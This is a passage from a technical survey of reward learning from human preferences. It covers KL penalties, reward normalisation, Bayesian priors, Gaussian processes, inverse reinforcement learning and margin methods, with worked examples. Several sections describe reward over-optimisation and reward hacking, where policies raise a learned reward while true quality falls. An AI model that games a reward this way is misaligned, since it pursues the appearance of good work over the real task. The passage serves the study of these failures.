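At first, the policy improves because most of the probability moves from the second answer to the first. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the remaining gains in learned reward come from moving probability to the third answer, which is the worst. Multiplying the rewards by 5 while keeping λ at 0.1 would give the last row. A reward can therefore be useful at one scale and harmful at another, even though it ranks the answers the same way.

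*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formula that explains the turning point. Let g be any property of an answer, such as its true quality or how much it flatters the user. Training to the KL optimum changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / (average of exp(r/λ))

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's answers. When λ is large, exp(r/λ) is nearly linear in r, so common answers dominate the covariance. When λ is small, a few answers with the highest rewards dominate it, even if they are rare. The learned reward in the example is positively correlated with quality across the reference policy's answers, but the third answer still takes over.

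How much a reward model's errors harm best-of-n depends on which answers they favor. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks answers correctly, so it can't make best-of-n get systematically worse as n grows.

A KL penalty is especially weak against reward errors on rare answers. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and the policy raises it to 1%. The KL divergence grows by only about 0.08, so with λ = 0.1 the change improves the training objective if the answer's reward is more than about 0.8 above average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not prevent over-optimisation when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

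Over-optimisation still appears in recent experiments. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with reinforcement learning. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In an early check on 84 examples, accuracy had already fallen to 33% while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same problem with direct preference optimisation and best-of-n. It adds that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time.

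Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move, given the amount of preference data. Their theory gives each possible answer an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

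σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL budget sets the first limit. The data set the second, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2 log n) above average. If p = 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by 14%. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger KL budget can't raise the overall limit, but it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

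In experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and much smaller reward models were trained on those labels. This type of law explained 97–99% of the variation in true reward. Real reward models can generalize from one answer to similar ones, but the theory assumes that each answer's reward is independent, so a comparison provides no information about answers that nobody has compared.

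### What normalisation can repair

Teams often normalise rewards before training a policy. The simplest method subtracts the average reward over a large sample of answers and divides by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues computed one average and one standard deviation for each reward model from 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Normalising removes any added constant and overall scale, which binary labels don't determine, so a given λ has roughly the same effect with different reward models.

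Normalisation corrects a margin that is small only because the weights are small. In the four-option example, it makes the weights (3, 2) and (0.003, 0.002) identical. It does not correct a margin that is small relative to the spread of the utilities. The weights (0.501, 1), for example, put P ahead of Q by 0.002 and R ahead of S by 1.499. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four utilities, about 0.54, gives leads of 0.004 and 2.75. If P and Q are equally likely under the reference policy and λ is 0.1, P's share of their combined probability rises only to 50.9%.

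A single scale also can't correct differences between prompts. After this normalisation, the utility differences in Razin and colleagues' shrunken reward were still far too small on half the prompts. Some training methods therefore normalise each prompt separately. GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. With two answers, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1 whether the original rewards differ by 0.002 or by 1.

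Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, restores the learning signal on prompts with tiny reward differences, but it also treats all prompts as equally important. A trivial difference in wording between two good answers produces as strong an update as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one. If the tiny difference is mostly error in the reward model, the policy learns the error at full strength. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying rewards by a large number can also amplify noise, because when the true gradient is small, estimates from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the results. They ran the shrunken-reward experiment with RLOO, which compares sampled answers without dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards, so it does not show how well GRPO would have performed.

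Neither kind of normalisation corrects the relative sizes of the differences among answers to the same prompt. In the three-answer example, the third answer still ranks highest after we subtract any constant and divide by any positive number, and its lead over the first is still 56% (0.10/0.18) of the first's lead over the second.

Wang and colleagues tested relative sizes directly. They retrained a reward model to value headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before, and standardised every version with the same two constants. Before training any policy on the edited rewards, they forecast how much it would use each feature from the covariance, among answers to the same prompt, between the feature and the change in reward. Across six edited reward models, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast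 had the same sign at every starting policy. The forecasts also explained 82% of the measured changes in formatting and length after 200 steps. (They left out two other edited models because many answers ran to the length limit.)

The six starting policies had already trained for 600 steps on a standardised reward. On average, their answers still scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on that reward than on the average of two stronger reward models, also standardised. To remove this gap, the reward function would have to give less credit to features such as headers and length relative to the quality of the answer.

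## Adding a prior over utility functions

The weights (3, 2) and (2, 3) fit the two labels about medical answers equally well. A team can still choose between them if it says, before seeing any labels, which utility functions it considers plausible. A prior expresses this as a probability distribution over utility functions.

### Prior times likelihood

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels under a given utility function. For a linear utility with weights w,

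posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) · likelihood(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The MAP estimate (short for maximum a posteriori) is the weight vector with the highest posterior probability. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the MAP estimate minimises

Σ −log σ(w · dᵢ) − log prior(w)

The first part is the logistic loss over the training pairs. The second part acts as a penalty on implausible weights.

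The most common prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its density is proportional to exp(−|w|²/(2s²)), where |w| is the length of the weight vector, so the penalty is |w|²/(2s²) plus a constant. The logistic loss can't fall below zero, and the penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, so the weights that minimize their sum are finite even on separable data.

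In the four-option example, the labels and the prior both treat the two features symmetrically, so the best weights have the form (t, t). Both utility differences then equal t, and the quantity to minimise is 2 log(1 + e^(−t)) + t²/s². Its slope is zero when

t = s² / (1 + e^t)

This gives t ≈ 0.40 for s = 1 and t ≈ 3.36 for s = 10. P beats Q in 60% of comparisons under the first estimate and in 97% under the second. The labels are the same in both cases, so the prior has set the scale. S and Q tie under both estimates.

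A prior with a different centre breaks the tie. Suppose the team expects weights near (1, 0), meaning that facts matter and warnings don't. With s = 1, the MAP estimate is about (0.99, 0.64), so S scores higher than Q. A prior centred on (0, 1) gives (0.64, 0.99), so Q scores higher than S. Widening the first prior to s = 10 cuts S's lead from 0.35 to about 0.04, but no width reverses it. All of these estimates order both training pairs correctly, so the ranking of S and Q comes entirely from the prior.

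Under the Bradley-Terry model, choosing a wide prior amounts to assuming that raters will rarely disagree. The utility difference between S and Q, a − b, has a prior standard deviation of about 1.4s. With s = 10, most differences are so large that raters would hardly ever prefer the option with lower utility. Two raters should then agree about 94% of the time, compared with about 64% when s = 1. The 73% agreement among screened labellers that Kaufmann and colleagues cite would correspond to s of about 1.7, if S and Q were a typical pair. A team that knows its raters' agreement rate can therefore use it to help choose s.

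### One estimate or the whole posterior

Taken literally, a tie between S and Q means that the rater is indifferent. The posterior under the zero-centred prior instead puts half its probability on weights that rank S higher and half on weights that rank Q higher, with zero probability on an exact tie. Both give S a 50% chance of winning the next comparison, but only the posterior shows that the comparison would be worth making.

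The MAP estimate can also be far from a typical posterior value. Suppose the only data is one label, "A beats B", and the utility difference d has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The MAP estimate solves the same equation as before, so it is 3.36, but the posterior mean is about 7.8. The mean is higher because any d above about 3 makes the label nearly certain, so the label is not evidence against much larger values, which are plausible under the prior.

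Averaging σ(d) over the posterior gives a more cautious forecast than plugging in the MAP estimate. A's chance of winning the next comparison is 92% with averaging and 97% with the MAP estimate. The average is lower because the posterior puts some probability on small and negative values of d.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on the utilities, so it needs no linear form. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the utilities of any set of options have a joint normal distribution with mean zero, and that options with similar features have similar utilities. Their basic formula for the covariance between the utilities of options x and x′ is

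K(x, x′) = exp(−κ|x − x′|²/2)

where κ controls how fast the similarity fades with distance. Each utility has a prior variance of 1, since K(x, x) = 1.

For the labels, they assume normal rather than logistic errors, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model:

P(A beats B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the rater's error about each option. Suppose σ = 1, a rater prefers A to B, and these options are so unlike that their utilities are uncorrelated. The MAP estimate puts A at 0.36 and B at −0.36. A third option C, whose utility has a correlation of 0.5 with A's and none with B's, gets an estimate of 0.18, although nobody has compared C with anything.

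With more options, finding the MAP utilities is a convex problem, so it has no false minima for an algorithm to get stuck in. Chu and Ghahramani then approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, with a spread that matches the posterior's curvature there. This is called the Laplace approximation. If A and B now have posterior means μ_A and μ_B, the forecast for a new comparison is

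P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / σ*), with σ*² = 2σ² + Var(u(A) − u(B))

The second term in σ*² measures the model's uncertainty about the utility difference. It moves forecasts for unfamiliar pairs towards 50%. An option unlike anything in the training data keeps its prior mean of 0 and prior variance of 1.

The team still has to choose κ and σ. Chu and Ghahramani pick the values that maximise the evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over all the utility functions in the prior. The labels then help set the strength of the prior, so strictly speaking the prior is no longer stated in advance.

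They tested the method on five datasets with known numerical targets, such as house prices, and used those targets to label pairs of items. They trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs and tested on 20,000. The average error rate was between 12% and 18%, lower than that of a support vector machine (a method that maximises a margin) on all five datasets and significantly lower on three. On the computer processor dataset, for example, the error rate was 12.1%, compared with 15.3% for the support vector machine. The support vector machine also has a penalty, so these results compare two ways of choosing a solution and do not measure how much a prior adds to a fit without one.

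Computation time grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so extra labels add very little computation time when raters compare the same few hundred items many times. But in a language-model dataset, nearly every answer is new. A hundred thousand pairs would contain about 200,000 distinct answers, and the covariance matrix alone would have 40 billion entries.

Later work has kept the approach and relaxed its assumptions. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* generalises the model to include cyclic preferences, which a single utility function can't represent. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers people who can't perceive small differences and people with several conflicting utilities.

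### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, because many reward functions can explain an expert's actions. In an example from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), an expert keeps choosing an action that may lead to any of three states. The expert may value any one of these states, so Ramachandran and Amir compute a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

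Their likelihood assumes that the expert usually picks good actions:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return after taking action a in state s, and α represents how reliable the expert is. They suggest a uniform prior over a bounded range if the team knows nothing about the rewards. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. For a planning task with a few valuable goal states, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the lowest and highest possible rewards. They also design a prior for adventure games, in which similar states tend to have related rewards. For instance, whether a door is locked doesn't matter to an agent that has just picked up the treasure.

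Ramachandran and Amir warn that a MAP estimate can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks, as it would in the three-state example. Their Theorem 3 supports using the posterior mean instead. For a fixed policy, expected return is linear in the rewards, so its average over the posterior equals the return under the mean reward function. The best policy for the mean reward therefore minimizes expected loss.

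This result depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward in one candidate function leaves its best policy unchanged but doubles the function's influence on the average. The average is therefore meaningful only if the prior specifies how large rewards can be.

No formula gives the posterior mean, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and the best policy for it. At each step it proposes a small random change to the rewards and updates the policy if the current one is no longer the best. This usually takes little computation because the rewards have barely changed. The algorithm accepts every change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts any other change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. After many steps, the visited reward functions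 form a sample from the posterior.

They prove that the sampler converges quickly if the prior is uniform and the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this restriction doesn't limit the result, since one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But for a fixed α, smaller rewards make all actions almost equally attractive to the expert. In their proof, the log-likelihood can then vary only within a range that doesn't grow with N. The guarantee therefore seems to apply only when the evidence is weak.

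In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the output of an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function, and it led to better policies. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler that does a much simpler calculation at each step, scales better than PolicyWalk, and also works with continuous states.

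### Bayesian REX

Sampling is much easier with preferences than with an expert's actions. PolicyWalk needs the best policy for each reward function it tries in order to compute the probability of an action. Computing the probability of a preference between two trajectories only requires adding up the rewards along each one.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in Bayesian REX, a method tested on Atari video games. The method first trains a network to turn each screen into 64 features, partly through tasks that need no preferences, such as predicting which action the player took. It then freezes the features and learns only a linear reward from ranked demonstrations, using the Bradley-Terry model. The sampler adds a little random noise to the reward weights, rescales them to length 1, and accepts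 or rejects the result by the same kind of rule as PolicyWalk.

Evaluating each candidate takes only a few multiplications, because the computer can store the summed features of every demonstration. With 66 preferences, one for every pair among 12 demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours of policy training on a graphics card to draw one sample.

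The prior requires the weight vector to have length 1, which fixes the scale, and the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a nonnegative return. The second condition excludes weight vectors, possibly including some that fit the preferences well, because the model has only its 64 weights and no free constant to add to every trajectory's return. Brown and colleagues say that this condition just shifts the returns and leaves the likelihood unchanged, which would be true if the model had such a constant.

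They trained policies on both the MAP reward and the posterior mean reward. T-REX is an earlier method that fits one reward network to the same demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The scores are averages over 30 games.

| Game | Best demonstration | MAP reward | Posterior mean reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,870 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 391 | 221 |
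| Enduro | 84 | 135 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 606 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 961 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

The posterior mean did clearly better than the MAP estimate in Enduro and Seaquest. In the other three games, the gap was small compared with how much scores varied from one playthrough to the next. T-REX beat the posterior mean in two of the five games, so the information in the rest of the posterior is a better reason to use the Bayesian method than its scores are.

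Each sampled reward function gives its own estimate of a policy's return. Brown and colleagues report the average and the 5th percentile of these estimates for several policies, including some that do nothing useful.

| Game | Policy | Average estimate | 5% bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of four partly trained policies | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Takes no action | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
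| Breakout | Best of four partly trained policies | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a policy that takes no action survives until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps. Many sampled reward functions give a small reward for each step, so this useless policy has the highest average estimate. Its 5% bound is by far the lowest, which correctly marks it as risky.

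In Breakout, the same bound wrongly ranks the policy that scores 401 far below the one that scores nothing. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because the demonstrations never scored above 32 and so never reached the upper layers of bricks, which left the posterior with no evidence that those layers were worth hitting. The prior could not correct this mistake, but two more demonstrations did. When they added one game from each policy to the ranked demonstrations, the good one at the top and the useless one at the bottom, the bounds moved to 289.1 and −13.5.

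### Penalties in language-model reward models

Developers of language-model reward models seldom write down a prior, but many of the penalties they add have the same effect as one. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding (c/2)|w|² to the average loss per pair, where c sets its strength. Multiplying by the number of pairs m turns the average into a sum and gives the MAP formula with

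s² = 1/(mc)

If c = 0.01, the implied prior has a standard deviation of 1 with 100 pairs and 0.1 with 10,000 pairs. A true prior would not depend on the size of the dataset. A developer who keeps c fixed while collecting more labels strengthens the prior at the same rate as the evidence, so the shrinkage never goes away.

Reward centring adds a penalty on (r(preferred) + r(rejected))² to the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues used it to make their 25 reward models comparable. The penalty acts like a normal prior on the sum of the two rewards. It fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every reward for a prompt, but it doesn't directly constrain the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,000 sum to zero, so minimising the logistic loss can still increase the difference indefinitely.

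Centring can distort the rewards when one answer appears in several pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, the rewards in each pair can sum to zero only if A and C have the same reward, although A ought to rank above C. The practical benefit is also uncertain. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tried the penalty with weights between 0 and 0.1 but left it out of the default recipe.

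Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, apply a similar idea to a whole batch. They trace over-optimisation mainly to hidden states whose norms vary too much between answers. Since the reward is a linear function of the hidden state, one with a very large norm can produce an extreme reward. Their penalty pulls the sum of all rewards in a batch towards zero. In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, they report answers 40% shorter and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat quality.

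The gains are substantial, but the penalty's formula does not explain them. Rewards in a batch also sum to zero when every preferred answer gets 1,000 and every rejected answer gets −1,000. Any restraint on extreme rewards must come from how the penalty changes the shared network during training.

Another penalty trains a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, much like the Gaussian-process assumption that similar options have similar utilities. *reWordBench* (2025), which proposes it, rewrites the inputs to leading reward models without changing their meaning or the correct ranking, and finds that accuracy can fall well below chance. The penalty roughly halved this loss of accuracy on one set of difficult chat comparisons, and it also helped with changes unlike paraphrasing. When the reward models were used to improve a language model, outputs chosen with the penalized one won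 up to 59% of comparisons against outputs chosen with a standard one. Binary labels don't show that two wordings mean the same thing, so here the prior adds information that the labels lack.

### A reward model with a finite optimum

An ordinary reward model outputs a reward without estimating its uncertainty. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) shows an answer from a language model that was over-optimized against its learned reward. The prompt asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer names no company and repeatedly says that companies should ensure transparency and integrity. Its learned reward is 7.1, while its "gold" reward, which stands in for the true one, is −0.9.

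Sampling all the weights of a large network is impractical, so some recent methods train the network to output a distribution, whose meaning varies by method. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, so a wide spread can reflect an ambiguous answer or disagreement among raters. The fixed scale also keeps utility differences finite, although training still pushes preferred answers towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. Because the distribution covers one answer's score under a single set of network weights, it does not describe which other utility functions would fit the labels.

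*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts a prior on the probability z that answer A beats answer B. Its reward model, ICRM, takes N example preferences as input before it scores a new pair. It gives each answer a utility u and a confidence score, and these scores define a Beta distribution over z for the pair. A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β) and becomes narrower as α + β grows. In ICRM the mean is σ(u(A) − u(B)), the usual Bradley-Terry probability.

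If raters prefer A, the loss is

−(average of log z) + λ · KL(the Beta distribution, the uniform distribution)

The first term rewards confidence in A, and the second penalises any departure from the uniform prior on z. Theorem 3.2 in the paper shows that this loss has a single minimum, at α = 1 + 1/λ and β = 1. The corresponding utility difference is

u(A) − u(B) = log(1 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, the mean is 2/3, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a uniform prior and one win. With λ = 0.1, the mean is 11/12 and the utility difference is 2.4. Label smoothing at a rate of 1/12 would produce the same difference.

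In ICRM, as in label smoothing, repeating a label doesn't weaken the pull towards indifference. Each label adds its own copy of the penalty, so ten identical labels have the same optimum as one. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, ten wins out of ten would raise the mean from ⅔ to 11/12. Hong, Tang and Wang do divide λ by N, which raises the best difference to about 5.1 with λ = 0.1 and 16 examples. But those examples are preferences about different pairs, not repeated labels on the same one.

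The theorem assumes the output for each pair can take any value, so it doesn't show that only one set of network weights reaches the optimum. In the four-option example, a linear utility with weights (2.4, 2.4) would meet the target for both pairs, and S and Q would tie again.

The experiments suggest that the penalty itself is useful. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed a share of the example preferences and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model that also read examples, 0.25 for ICRM without the penalty, and 0.10 for ICRM with the penalty.

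Other gains are less clear. On the RM-Bench benchmark, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.2% with none. A small language model trained on mathematics using these reward models solved 53.8% of 500 test problems with λ = 0.1, compared with 51.4% for the Bradley-Terry model and 50.2% for λ = 0.5. Each of these three figures has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the Bradley-Terry model came from a different base network, so the comparison provides little evidence about the prior.

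### Shrinkage and feature units

A zero-centred prior shrinks real differences along with spurious ones. Suppose the true weights in the four-option example are (3, 2), and the labels for each pair exactly match the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With s = 1 and 100 labels per pair, the MAP estimate is about (2.43, 1.67). P's lead over Q falls from 4 to 3.2, and R's lead over S falls from 1 to 0.9. The larger difference shrinks more because 100 labels are weak evidence for distinguishing a 98% win rate from a 96% one. With 10,000 labels per pair, the estimate is (2.99, 1.99), and the shrinkage has almost disappeared.

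With a fixed KL penalty, the shrinkage affects the policy much as a larger λ would. This may help when the reward is unreliable, but it also weakens preferences that raters hold strongly.

The prior also depends on the units of the features, which should be irrelevant. Suppose someone records each useful fact as 10 points instead of 1 and leaves warnings as they were. The options and labels are the same, and the prior still has s = 1 for both weights. But the weight on facts can now be ten times smaller for the same effect on utility, so the prior penalizes it less. The MAP estimate now gives S a utility of 0.96 and Q a utility of 0.63, whereas they tied before the change.

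Standardising each feature removes the arbitrary units, but it assumes instead that a typical variation in one feature matters as much as a typical variation in another. In a neural network, pretraining sets the units of the hidden features, and features that already vary a lot need only small weights to affect the reward.

### Directions that the labels never test

Shrinkage fades with more labels only in directions that the labels test. In the version of the example with a list feature, the weight c on that feature cancels from both comparisons. If the prior treats c as independent of the other weights, then

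posterior(a, b, c) ∝ likelihood(a, b) · prior(a, b) · prior(c)

Summing the posterior over a and b leaves prior(c). If c began with mean zero and standard deviation 1, both are unchanged after a million labels. The limited-attention result has the same structure, so a prior could not recover the rater's true utilities there either.

The MAP estimate sets c to zero. This is a sensible default, but the estimate is zero both when raters don't care about lists and when nobody has asked them. The posterior standard deviation distinguishes the two cases because it shrinks only if the labels contain information about c.

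For the robot that saw only large red boxes beside small blue ones, a zero-centred prior gives size and redness equal weight, so a large blue box and a small red one get the same utility. The posterior for the difference between the two weights stays as wide as the prior, however many labels of the same kind the robot gets.

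## Maximising utility differences

A team that doesn't want to state a prior can instead require each preferred option to have a clearly higher utility than the option it was preferred to. Depending on what else the team holds fixed, this may rule out weights such as (0.501, 1), which fit both labels in the four-option example but put P only 0.002 ahead of Q.

### A required difference needs a bound on the weights

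Suppose every preferred option must lead by at least 1. Multiplying the weights (0.501, 1) by 500 gives (250.5, 500), and P now leads Q by exactly 1. The four options keep the same ranking, and P's lead is still tiny compared with R's lead over S, which has grown to 749.5. Any error-free weights with margin m can meet this requirement, because multiplying them by 1/m makes the margin 1.

The requirement has an effect only once the weights have a maximum size. Wirth and colleagues describe a loss that counts a pair as wrong unless the utility difference exceeds a threshold ε. If the weight vector has length 1 and ε = 0.5, the error-free wedge in the example shrinks from 37 degrees to about 11. The remaining weights still give different rankings of S and Q. The threshold also excludes (3, 2), whose normalised margin is only 0.28, so if those are the true weights, the team has ruled them out.

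### The largest smallest difference

Instead of choosing a threshold, the team can raise it until only one weight vector is left:

maximise m, subject to w · dᵢ ≥ m for every pair i, and |w| ≤ 1

The result is the maximum-margin solution. In the example, the two utility differences are 2a − b and 2b − a, which sum to a + b. The smaller difference is at most half that sum, and for a weight vector of length 1, (a + b)/2 is largest when a = b. So the maximum-margin weights point in the direction (1, 1), with a normalised margin of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

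Textbooks usually write the problem the other way round. Fix the required difference at 1 and look for the shortest weights that achieve it:

minimise |w|², subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 for every pair i

Scaling error-free weights to a margin of 1 makes their length 1 divided by their normalised margin, so the shortest weights have the largest normalised margin. The solution is also unique, because if two different vectors of the same minimal length met all the constraints, their average would meet them too and be shorter.

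The solution is unique, even though the labels contain no more information than before. With weights (1, 1), S and Q tie, as they did under IPO's finite target and under the zero-centred prior. A feature that never differs within a pair gets a weight of zero, because any other value would lengthen the weight vector without increasing any pair's utility difference.

### Contradictory labels and the ranking SVM

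When two labels for the same pair conflict, the smallest difference can be at most zero, and setting every weight to zero achieves this. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* that minimising the worst error on conflicting labels can produce a reward function that is zero everywhere.

The ranking SVM (short for support vector machine) avoids the problem by letting each pair miss the target at a price. It gives pair i a slack ξᵢ, which is the amount by which its utility difference falls short of 1, and solves

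minimise ½|w|² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The best slack for a pair is max(0, 1 − w · dᵢ), the hinge loss. The constant C sets how heavily a shortfall is penalised relative to the length of the weights. In the original two-label example, the solution is (1, 1) when C is at least 1 and (C, C) when C is smaller, so lowering C below 1 shrinks all the utilities.

Slack can behave oddly when labels conflict. If the label "Q beats P" is added to the original two, the two hinge losses for the P–Q pair add up to 2 for any difference between −1 and 1. These two labels therefore have no influence in that range, and the length penalty decides. For C of at least 0.2, the shortest suitable weights are (−0.2, 0.4). They put R ahead of S by the required 1, but they also put Q ahead of P by 0.8 and give useful facts a negative weight. Adding one more label for P over Q changes the weights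 to (1, 1), if C is at least 1. P then leads Q by the full margin of 1, even though one of the three labels for that pair favours Q.

The squared length in this objective is the same penalty that a normal prior gives, but the hinge loss isn't the negative logarithm of a preference probability. If it were, e^(−loss) for "A beats B" and for "B beats A" would add up to the same total at every utility difference. But the total is 0.74 at a difference of 0 and 1.14 at a difference of 1. A ranking SVM therefore orders the options without estimating how often raters would choose each one.

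Kim and colleagues keep a set of reward functions instead of choosing one. They limit each reward to between −1 and 1 and accept any function that scores no preferred trajectory below the rejected one by more than a chosen amount. They suggest starting with a large amount and reducing it until the set is empty or trivial. In simulations with 10 states and 2 actions, their method improved faster as labels were added than a method based on the Bradley-Terry model. However, the simulated rater never made a mistake, which suits a method built on constraints and violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions.

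They also bound how often a new label would break the same limit. The bound depends on the number of labels but not on the size of the model, so it seems to hold only for a reward function chosen before anyone sees the labels. A flexible model could give every preferred trajectory in the data a lead of 1 over its alternative and every trajectory outside the data a reward of zero. It would fall short of a required lead of 1 on nearly every new pair, however many labels it had fitted.

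### The largest total difference

A simpler objective adds up the utility differences:

maximise Σ w · dᵢ, subject to |w| ≤ 1

The sum of the utility differences equals w · (Σ dᵢ), so the best weights point in the direction of the summed difference vectors, and the team can find them without optimisation software. In the example, (2, −1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 1), which is the same direction as the maximum-margin weights.

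Now count "P beats Q" twice, perhaps because a second rater agreed. The sum becomes

2 × (2, −1) + (−1, 2) = (3, 0)

and the best weights of length 1 are (1, 0). P leads Q by 2, but R now trails S by 1. The objective has traded away a correct ordering for a larger total, although weights such as (1, 1) satisfy every label. Repeating a label has no effect on the maximum-margin solution, since the same constraint applies once or twice.

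The survey by Wirth and colleagues collects losses from different preference-learning methods. The table shows several of them at four values of the utility difference d, with the threshold ε set to 0.5.

| Loss | Formula | d = −1 | d = 0.002 | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 if d ≤ ε, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking SVM (hinge) | max(0, 1 − d) | 2 | 0.998 | 0 | 0 |
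| Logistic | −log σ(d) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| Linear | −d | 1 | −0.002 | −1 | −10 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | −2d if d ≤ 0, otherwise −d | 2 | −0.002 | −1 | −10 |

The linear loss gives the largest total difference. Wirth and colleagues trace it to a robotics method that adds a multiple of the feature difference to the weights after each label. One pair can outweigh another because this loss gives extra credit for a difference of 10. The last loss in the table doubles the penalty for errors, which helps only a little. It ties R with S when the data contain two copies of "P beats Q", and ranks them wrongly again when there are three.

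The hinge and logistic losses give little or no extra credit for a large utility difference, so large differences on some pairs are much less likely to outweigh errors on others. The threshold loss gives no extra credit, but Wirth and colleagues note that it is hard to optimise and penalises small and large errors equally.

How much weight each comparison gets is a choice. Wirth and colleagues suggest that comparisons among the best trajectories, or those involving dangerous ones, might deserve more weight, but they report that all available methods weight every comparison equally.

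### Margins in inverse reinforcement learning

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell faced the same ambiguity in 2000, when they tried to infer a reward function from an expert's policy. They needed a rule to exclude the all-zero reward, which fits any policy. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they required the expert's action to be optimal in every state. Among the reward functions that met this condition, they chose the one with the largest gap between the values of the best and second-best actions, summed over states. The all-zero reward has a total gap of zero, so any candidate with a positive gap ranks above it.

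As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell limit the size of the rewards so that the gaps can't grow indefinitely. They also subtract a penalty, κ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes as encouraging simpler rewards.

Suppose an expert picks the first of three actions in a one-step task, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Without a penalty, the best rewards are (1, −1, −1), with a gap of 2 between the first action and the others. If the penalty weight κ is between ½ and 1, the best rewards are (1, 0, 0). If κ is above 1, they are (0, 0, 0), so the penalty brings back the reward function that Ng and Russell wanted to exclude. The second and third actions get equal rewards in all three cases, even if the expert considered the second almost as good as the first.

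Their optimality constraints prevent the outright errors that a plain sum can make, but the smallest gap can still be zero. In the four-option example with "P beats Q" counted twice, suppose we maximise the total while requiring each winner to score at least as high as the option it beat. The weights are then proportional to (2, 1), which puts P well above Q but leaves R and S tied.

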